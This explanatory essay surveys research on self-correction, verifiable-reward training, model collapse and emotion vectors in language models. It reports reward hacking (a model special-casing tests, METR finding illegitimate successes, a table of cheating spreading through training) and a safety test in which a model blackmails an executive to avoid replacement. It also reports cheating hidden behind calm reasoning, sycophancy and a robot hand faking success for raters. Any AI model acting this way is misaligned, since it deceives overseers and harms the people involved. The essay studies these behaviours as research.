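A chatbot and its user can confirm each other's mistakes for weeks because neither brings in new information. Experiments with answer keys, program tests, proof checkers, human writing and robots help show whether the correction they lack must come from the physical world or can come from any source independent of them.

### Asking a model to look again

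Language models that review their own answers without any outside signal can become less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday matters fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options were often plausible, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

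Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the mathematics problems and GPT-3.5 to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Guessing could produce much of GPT-3.5's gain. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer is ruled out, two different guesses among the remaining four will include the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

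A little algebra shows why the stopping rule matters so much. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

next *a* = *a* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

If revision fixes wrong answers at a constant rate *r* and spoils right ones at a constant rate *h*, accuracy moves towards *r* ÷ (*r* + *h*) from any starting point. An answer key that stops the model from revising right answers sets *h* to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Without a key, a more accurate model has more right answers to spoil. GPT-4 started with 95.5% of its answers right, so revision would have helped only if *r* were more than 21 times *h*.

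Newer models gain more from revising their answers without outside feedback, but the gain depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that require setting each variable to "true" or "false" so that a whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find, but it can be checked by substituting the values into the formula. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and at worst it turned 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the share of answers turned from right to wrong reached 13%. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers and spoiled 13.25%. In a word game with no single right answer, the same model replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

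The logic puzzles show that a model can partly check its own answers when checking uses a different and easier procedure than finding them. Substituting values into a formula exposes a wrong solution regardless of the reasoning that led to it. But a model asked whether its opinion of a film still seems right probably repeats the process that produced the opinion.

Reasoning models often recheck an answer before giving it, but this usually doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight such models on mathematics problems. After a model wrote down a possible answer, over 90% of its re-examinations left that answer unchanged, and the extra work raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The count excludes mistakes a model caught before its first answer, and much of the useful correction may happen at that stage.

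Some models can also correct a mistake but don't try. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of their own errors in cases where they could correct the same error in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error cut these failures by 89.3%. The word contains no information about what went wrong, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct it. "Wait" can't help a model that lacks the relevant fact. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) finds that long reasoning often repeats the wrong answer a model gives without reasoning, with more elaborate support.

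### Learning to revise

Developers can also train a model to revise its answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition mathematics problems twice and rewarded it for correct answers. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to give its best answer first and then not change it, so they added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

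| | Accuracy at first attempt | Accuracy after revision | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Where accuracy would settle at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% | 86% |

The last column applies the formula above. Its figures for the trained model are optimistic, because Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision and revision fixes the easiest errors first. Most of the improvement in revision came from keeping correct answers unchanged.

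During training, a program independently checked the model's answers against a key. The finished model had no key, but it still revised its answers better than it had before training. If corrections from a body work the same way, a developer might need them only during training.

A model also has to reject objections that are wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, asked two small models 327 questions and then responded to each answer with counterarguments from 17 challengers. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, they ended on the right answer 84% and 93% of the time. Both models often yielded to the challenger, whether or not it was right. Further training for accuracy improved their first answers but didn't make them better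 at telling right objections from wrong ones.

Abbasloo and Cheng then trained each model to argue against its own answer, judge the objection, and answer again. A program checked the first answer, the judgment and the final answer against an answer key, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for refusing a valid correction. The trained models abandoned right answers less often than models with ordinary training, by 25 and 36 percentage points on average, even against challengers they hadn't faced in training. Abbasloo and Cheng conclude that a model can generate the opposition it needs. But the training still relied on an outside answer key, without which the model would have had no signal about which objections were valid.

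### Training on checkable answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a detailed account of how training on checkable answers works. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a model that had learned to predict text and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to a question whose answer is known.
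2. A program compares each final answer with the key or, for code, runs it on test cases. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one doesn't. (There is also a reward for putting the answer in the required format.)
3. The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the words of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

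Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and each right answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

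During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often. Guo and colleagues had rewarded only the result and its format, but these habits apparently helped to produce right answers.

R1-Zero learned from signals produced by comparing text and running programs, with no sensors and no stake in survival. Its training method compares each solution with other attempts at the same question, whereas PPO, an older method that uses more compute, trains a value function. R1-Zero therefore supports Sutskever's remark that developers can manage without a value function. However, its method assigns credit crudely, since a solution with faulty reasoning still gets full marks if its answer is right.

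### Checks during the work

A proof checker can give feedback even on a problem nobody has solved, where there is no answer key. Lean, a widely used proof checker, lists the goals that remain to be proved. Each command in the proof, called a tactic, either closes a goal or breaks it into smaller ones. In a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even, for example, a tactic might split the problem into even *n* and odd *n*. If the model then proves only the even case, every step is valid but Lean still lists the odd case as open. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this difference between a valid step and a finished proof to reward a model for individual steps.

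Lean's error messages help models more with how a proof is written than with how to prove the result. In *MathAdv* (2026), two models received these messages and could try again, for up to three turns. Both improved, mostly by fixing errors in how they had written the proof. After that, they tended to fail because they had applied the wrong theorem or left goals open. Lean can identify a step that doesn't follow, but not whether the whole approach is hopeless. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could also search a library of known results, and it proved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove without such tools.

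Even complete and exact feedback doesn't guarantee a correction. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts under strict rules, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed everything still wrong, including how many words to add or remove. The models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%, but the smallest model succeeded only 17.4% of the time. Size explains only part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% while Qwen3 32B, which is four times larger, reached 56.0%.

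The word-count task comes close to measuring the correction *k* from the simple feedback loop. If a draft is *d* words too long and the model removes *k* × *d* words, the next error is (1 − *k*) × *d*. A model that removes 20 words when told to remove 20 has a *k* of 1. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words and added too few. A related model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the length unchanged when the program's feedback called for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, which is a *k* of zero. Models that failed also tended to repeat an earlier draft exactly, and were less likely to recover afterward. The strongest models, which have no body, nearly always acted on the feedback correctly.

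### How far checks can carry a long task

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

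A 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability is less impressive when failure has serious consequences. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, that horizon would mean a 5.6% chance of failure per hour, and the model would be 80% reliable only on tasks shorter than about four hours. The tasks are software tasks with clear criteria for success, and agents can usually run their code as they go. METR doesn't compare agents that can run their code with agents that can't, so its results show that a model can stay on course through a long task, but not how much running the code helps.

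*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000, and the finished compiler could build Linux. When the tests were small programs, the copies could work on different faults. Linux was one large test, so every copy ran into the same fault and they overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, translate most of Linux and left only some files to the new one. The copies could then trace a failure to those files and work separately again.

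The full Linux build had been an accurate and independent check from the start, but a result of "it doesn't work" gave the copies too little to act on. Even with tests, new features often broke old ones towards the end, and the compiler still needed GCC for part of the Linux start-up code. A compiler is also unusually easy to check, because GCC could already supply the right behaviour for almost any program.

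### When the check becomes the target

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Claude Opus 4 did this when it wrote a special case for the test it kept failing. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

Training can make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a model tries to solve programming problems honestly 99% of the time and passes the tests in a tenth of those attempts. The other 1% of the time, it cheats on the tests and always passes. Suppose also that each round of training weights each approach by how often it passes.

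| Round | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% | 0.9% |

The scores improved in every round while the model got worse at the task. The tests were independent of the model and correctly rejected honest attempts that failed, but they passed tricks as well as honest solutions.

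A reviewer that catches most tricks may still let them spread. If honest work succeeds 10% of the time and the reviewer catches a trick 80% of the time, the trick passes twice as often as honest work, and it spreads. If the reviewer catches it 95% of the time, the trick passes only 5% of the time and dies out. But on harder problems, where honest work succeeds only 2% of the time, a trick that passes 5% of the time still spreads, so harder tasks need checks that are harder to trick.

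For this reason, Guo and colleagues marked reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a trained model. They had no such rules for qualities like helpfulness, so they trained models to predict people's preferences and act as judges. They used these judges only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit the judges' flaws. They consider it an open problem how to use this kind of training for tasks that nobody can mark reliably, such as writing.

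### Keeping the original data

As generated text spreads online, developers may also train new models on what older models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) simulated this by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, training the next on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about old buildings led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In this process, which they call model collapse, rare material disappears first, and the output later loses most of its resemblance to the original.

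Even a very simple model shows the effect. Suppose it records only the average length of ten sentences and their variance, the average squared distance from that average. It then generates ten new lengths with this average and variance, and the next model learns from those. Ten numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the measured variance comes out at nine-tenths of the true variance on average. The loss repeats in every generation:

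| Generation | Variance when each model learns only from the last one's output | Variance when each model also learns from the ten original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.97 |

In the middle column, all the sentences end up almost the same length. Because each sample's average is slightly off, that length drifts as the variance shrinks, and typically ends up about one original standard deviation from where it started. So the process becomes very stable around a more or less arbitrary length. In the last column, half of each model's data comes from a source the models can't alter, which pulls the average and the variance back every time.

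Shumailov and colleagues found a similar benefit in their language models, which deteriorated much less when a tenth of the original text stayed in the training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers add each generation's output to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if the data accumulate. Each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data, half for the second and a third for the third, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share, so the total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64 times the first generation's error. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models, images and molecules.

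Later work makes the remedy look less complete. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) shows mathematically that even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) finds that generated data can be useful if a program or another model first selects the good examples, even imperfectly. Training a model only on its own solutions that pass a proof checker is therefore very different from training it on everything it writes.

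The original text stops the drift, even though it isn't physical feedback, because later models can't change it. Developers also need new human data to keep up with later events, but this data becomes less independent of models as more people write with their help.

### Robots that drift off course

Physical contact alone may not keep a system on course or give robots an advantage over text-only models. Engineers often train robots by imitation learning, in which the robot copies the actions of a human expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the length of the task.

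Suppose a car copies a good driver and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, as long as it is where the driver would have been. A mistake takes it towards the edge of the road, where the driver never went, so it has no example to copy and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. In that case, it averages about 0.05 wrong steps over 10 steps and about 4.9 over 100, roughly 90 times as many for a task ten times as long. If the car could recover at once from each mistake, it would average only 0.1 wrong steps over 100.

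The car's camera always shows the edge of the road, but the car hasn't learned how to respond to it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell address this with a method called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert records what he would have done at each point, and the learner trains on these corrections along with the earlier data before driving again. If the expert can recover from a mistake, errors now grow only in proportion to the length of the task. In a racing game, a learner trained this way stopped falling off the track, while one that saw only more good driving hardly improved. The improvement came from a person's corrections and involved no physical contact, because the road was simulated.

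Errors can grow even faster in robots, because their movements are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even where disturbances would die out without the imitator. In that case, the imitator's own reactions amplify the errors. If they enlarge a deviation by 10% at each step, one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

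Many robots now plan a short series of movements and complete it before reacting to new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning for Continuous Control* (Zhang et al., 2025) shows that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the physical system is stable by itself. Responding poorly to frequent feedback can be worse than briefly not responding. When the system is not stable by itself, as in balancing a pole, the robot needs data that show how to recover.

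The same problem affects robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence addressed it in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) by training such a model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who took over by remote control when the robot was going wrong. It also trained a value function to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled how much work the robot got through and roughly halved its failures.

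The robots had cameras and handled real objects both before and after this training, so contact with the world can't explain the improvement. It must come from the corrections, the record of attempts or the value function. The value function gives some support to the view that reasoning needs an emotion-like signal, but the robots got all three together, so the overall result doesn't show how much the value function contributed.

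### Does the check have to be physical?

The checks that worked did so because the reasoner's mistakes didn't also affect them. Suppose a model gets 10% of its steps wrong. A reviewer who misses a fifth of those errors leaves 2% of the steps wrong. A copy of the model that shares its misconceptions might miss nine-tenths of them and leave 9% wrong. Huang and colleagues found that independence matters even among copies. Copies of GPT-3.5 that read and debated one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

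Physical feedback has the advantage of not depending on opinion, since a badly designed shelf falls even if everyone likes the design. But it is often slow and noisy, and it can be hard to trace to a cause. A broken shelf, like the failed Linux build, doesn't show which decision was wrong. Physical feedback can also be gamed. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed to be grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A real hand filmed by a real camera could create the same false impression.

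A good check therefore has to accurately measure what matters, arrive while the reasoner can still act on it, and stay reliable when the reasoner is under pressure to pass it. Whether a physical check meets these conditions depends on the task. Hanging a shelf requires someone or something to test the wall, but physical measurements are useless for checking a proof, where Lean is nearly ideal. The word-count experiment and the imitation learners also show that no check helps a reasoner that hasn't learned how to use it.

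None of these experiments settles the question directly. A direct test would give two groups of models the same task and the same information about their mistakes at the same moments, one group through a robot's sensors and the other as text from an outside instrument. If both groups reasoned equally stably, the body would matter only as a source of information. If the first group did better, acting in the world would provide something that a written report of the results leaves out.

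## Emotion-like processing inside text-trained models

Engineers deliberately added the value function to those robots. A language model may acquire something that works like emotion without anyone adding it, because tracking how people feel helps it predict human writing. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel takes risks that a calm one wouldn't. Post-training then teaches the model to write as a helpful assistant, and what it has learned about human characters may carry over to that role.

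In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion-like processing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They call what they found "functional emotions" but do not claim that the model feels anything.

### Finding the emotion vectors

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in this space of numbers that goes with one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found the vectors as follows:

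1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "calm" to "desperate" and "brooding".
2. They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. A character had to feel the emotion, but the instructions barred the word itself and its direct synonyms.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
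4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which left what was distinctive about that one.
5. They recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from each vector. This took out patterns that had nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose the model represented each token with only two numbers. If the stories about desperation average (5, 3) and all the stories together average (4, 1), the difference is (1, 2). If neutral dialogues vary mainly in the first number, removing that direction leaves (0, 2), so the second number measures desperation. Researchers can measure how active this vector is in any new text. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activations while it runs. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is a twentieth as long as a typical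 activation at that layer.

To check whether the vectors had only captured quirks of the stories, the researchers tried them on a large collection of other documents. Each vector was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. In a more demanding test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes. When the dose rises from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers. Since the user's emotional words stay the same, the vector seems to respond to the danger in the situation.

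### What the model prefers

If emotion vectors work like a value signal, they should affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose one activity from every possible pair in a set of 64. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a type of rating borrowed from chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

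Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering towards "blissful" raised the average score by 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them after the "blissful" increase and about 15% after the "hostile" decrease. Across 35 vectors, the ones that best predicted the model's choices also tended to shift them the most.

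This looks like the kind of quick estimate of good and bad that the value-signal view requires. But the model only stated its preferences and never had to act on them. The steering strength was also 0.5, ten times the strength needed to change the model's behaviour in the next experiments.

### Blackmail and cheating

In one safety test, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too readily recognized that it was being tested.

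In another test, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one of the checks requires an answer about five times faster than is possible in the programming language. The numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a model can pass with a function that looks at a few of them and applies a formula, but that function gives wrong answers for some other lists. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail or to this trick when the steering strength was 0.05.

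| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. Steering can show what a vector does when researchers amplify it, but not how much it matters in ordinary use. Two findings suggest that the effect isn't just an artefact. Steering towards and away from "desperate" had opposite effects, which would be odd if steering merely disrupted the model. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active on versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail, though the correlation wasn't perfect.

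In one programming run without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt. It spiked when the model considered the trick and fell when the trick passed the tests, although the function was still wrong. As an error signal, it tracked the test results rather than the quality of the code. A signal like this can keep a reasoner working on a problem, but it can also push the reasoner towards whatever ends the failure soonest.

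When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", its distress often showed in its writing, with outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating. On the list task, steering towards "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but the written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, suggests that developers monitor the vectors themselves while a model is in use.

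Unpleasant states didn't always make blackmail more likely. Steering away from "nervous" raised the rate of blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations, so nervousness seems to have restrained it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both lowered the rate. Steering towards anger raised it up to a point, but stronger steering disrupted the model's planning, and it told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

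The effects may also differ between models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards negative ones made them rarer. If that is right, developers can't assume that emotional steering that helps one model will help another.

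### Flattery and harshness

Making models calmer can have drawbacks. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm", "happy" or "loving", it flattered users more. Steering away from these emotions reduced the flattery but made the model harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on flattery.

One test message comes from a user who believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model produces a polite disagreement, with a question about how many paintings didn't come true and a suggestion to paint something specific, date it and have a witness seal it. Steering towards "loving" produces a reply that the user's art "connects past, present and future". Steering away from "loving" produces much the same advice as no steering, but blunter. Steering away from "calm" produces swearing and a demand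 that the user see a psychiatrist immediately.

The same state can therefore steady a model in one situation and do harm in another. Calm makes a model less likely to respond to failed tests with desperation and then cheating. But it also makes the model less likely to push back when a user needs a false belief corrected, which could feed a spiral between user and chatbot. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models should act like a trusted adviser, who disagrees honestly but warmly. They also warn against punishing a model for expressing negative emotions, since it might learn to hide them while they continue to affect its behaviour.

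### Where the vectors come from

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the pre-trained model, before any post-training, to find out when it had acquired these patterns. Its emotional responses correlated with those of the post-trained model at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. The researchers conclude that the model largely inherited its emotion concepts from pre-training.

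Post-training then made the vectors for states such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The shift was much the same for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, and may reflect Anthropic's efforts to make the model neither gushing nor hostile. For example, when a user calls the model practically perfect, the earlier version sounds flattered, while the post-trained version replies that such praise makes it a bit uncomfortable.

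None of this shows that text alone was enough, because Sonnet 4.5 also takes in images. Transcripts from its reinforcement learning show it operating graphical interfaces, with the "frustrated" vector active when an interface didn't respond as expected. In another transcript, the model counts the words in an image over and over, and the "hysterical" vector is active as it announces one final answer after another. Simpler models provide better evidence about text alone.

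### The same patterns in other models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models from four families. Steering towards emotions such as "calm", "hostile" and "desperate" moved all nine in the expected direction. The reported measure is how active the target emotion became, not whether the models' decisions changed. The smallest model, GPT-2, learned only to predict text, so its result suggests that predicting text is enough to produce emotion-related patterns that can be steered.

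In Sonnet 4.5, the direction in which the emotion vectors vary most correlates with how pleasant people say each emotion is (0.81). The direction with the next most variation correlates with arousal, or how intense the emotion is (0.66). The Anthropic researchers weren't surprised, since a much simpler program that compares the meanings of words might produce a similar arrangement. Other researchers have checked whether the vectors are arranged in the same way elsewhere.

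In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated this analysis on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Anthropic hadn't released its code, so they reconstructed the method from the published description, using nine stories for each emotion. They found the pleasantness direction in both models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. These figures come from the best layer in each model, so they are slightly inflated. The direction appeared only in the second half of the layers in Apertus, while in Gemma it appeared early and then faded.

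Arousal was harder to find, and the result depended on which model wrote the stories. With Gemma's stories, the two models' best correlations were 0.45 and 0.41, but with Apertus's stories, neither exceeded 0.21. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. They didn't steer either model, so they can't say whether these patterns affect the models' behavior.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional language. In Llama-3.2-3B, they ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly they pushed towards an emotion, then switched off the top ones. Switching off two to four neurons per layer produced most of the effect, and switching off as many as 128 added little. They could make the model express a chosen emotion 99.65% of the time by adjusting such neurons and a few components that control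 attention, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering. They repeated the analysis on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. This is detailed evidence about how a model comes to sound angry or afraid, but they didn't test whether its reasoning also changed.

### Frustration that builds up

A more direct test of stability is whether an emotional state grows over a conversation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models various tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. A language model then scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, the average score for Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with fewer than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Some of Gemma's replies turned into capitals and rows of sad faces.

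The scoring may have favored Claude, which was rated calm, because the researchers had links to Anthropic and a Claude model scored the replies. However, when GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rescored a sample of them, its scores were within one point of the originals 78% of the time.

Gemma's average frustration would rise in this way if each turn multiplied it by 1.2, which would be a runaway loop, but also if each rejection added about 0.6. To see what happens without further rejections, Soligo and colleagues had models continue partly written replies. From a neutral opening, Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the version without post-training. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo, two other open models, never did. Before post-training, all three families behaved similarly, so post-training seems to have made Gemma less stable and the others more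 stable.

Reassuring words in the prompt only partly reduced Gemma's frustrated replies, and retraining worked much better. Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same question to make the preferred one more likely. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%, without lowering its scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Signs of negative emotion inside the model also fell, which suggests that the training did more than suppress its outward expression.

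The retrained model still struggled to get out of a spiral once it was in one. When it continued from near the end of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher, and none of the models in this test recovered reliably.

These scores measure tone, and a frustrated reply can still be correct. To test whether frustration affects correctness, an experimenter could steer a model towards frustration while it keeps a running total, plant an error, and see whether later errors become more common.

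### How long a state lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Claude has a lasting emotional state, like that of a person who gets terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The emotion vectors they identified represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If the model is writing a story, for instance, they represent the character's emotions. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and invented people, with a separate set for the other person in a conversation.

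The vectors' activity just before the model starts its reply predicts the emotion of that reply well, with a correlation of 0.87. Their activity at the end of the user's message predicts it less well, with a correlation of 0.59. So the model seems to prepare its own tone before replying rather than just echo the user's.

The researchers also searched for a lasting state. They wrote dialogues in which a character felt an emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. The classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a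 form that these methods miss.

A model can behave consistently without a persistent emotional state because it can use earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one. A person can stay angry long after an insult, but if these findings are right, a model has to recover the anger from the text each time. A spiral like Gemma's might therefore end if the software deleted the failed attempts from the model's input, although the model would lose whatever it could have learned from them.

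*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports how long a user's emotion stays detectable inside two small models as they write a reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. This persistence need not be anything like a mood, because a reply to an angry complaint usually keeps discussing the complaint.

Engineers can also add a lasting mood from outside the model. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), a simple rule carries an agent's mood from one turn to the next. For example, the new mood might be 80% of the old one plus 20% of the emotion in the latest message. An insult scored at −10 would then lower a neutral mood from 0 to −2, and after ten neutral messages the mood would be back to about −0.2. The agent with such a rule recovered gradually after hostile messages, while a version that recalculated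 its mood from scratch each turn did not. This difference is almost true by definition, since a mood that doesn't carry over has nothing to recover from. The rule stabilizes the agent's mood, but this result doesn't show whether it also makes the agent's reasoning steadier.

### Do these states work like emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argue that the results for Claude fall short of functional emotion. They judge the model by whether its states serve two functions that emotions serve in people. They don't count it against the model that it has no face, no racing heart and perhaps no feelings.

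The first is appraisal, which means judging whether a situation is new, whether it matters and whether one can control it. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar, and the Tylenol test seems to be an example. But the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain imaging hasn't found a consistent pattern for each emotion. They therefore think a single reliable vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than like being afraid. They may be right, but the method would have produced a single vector in either case, because averaging over 1,200 stories discards whatever varies between one instance of fear and another.

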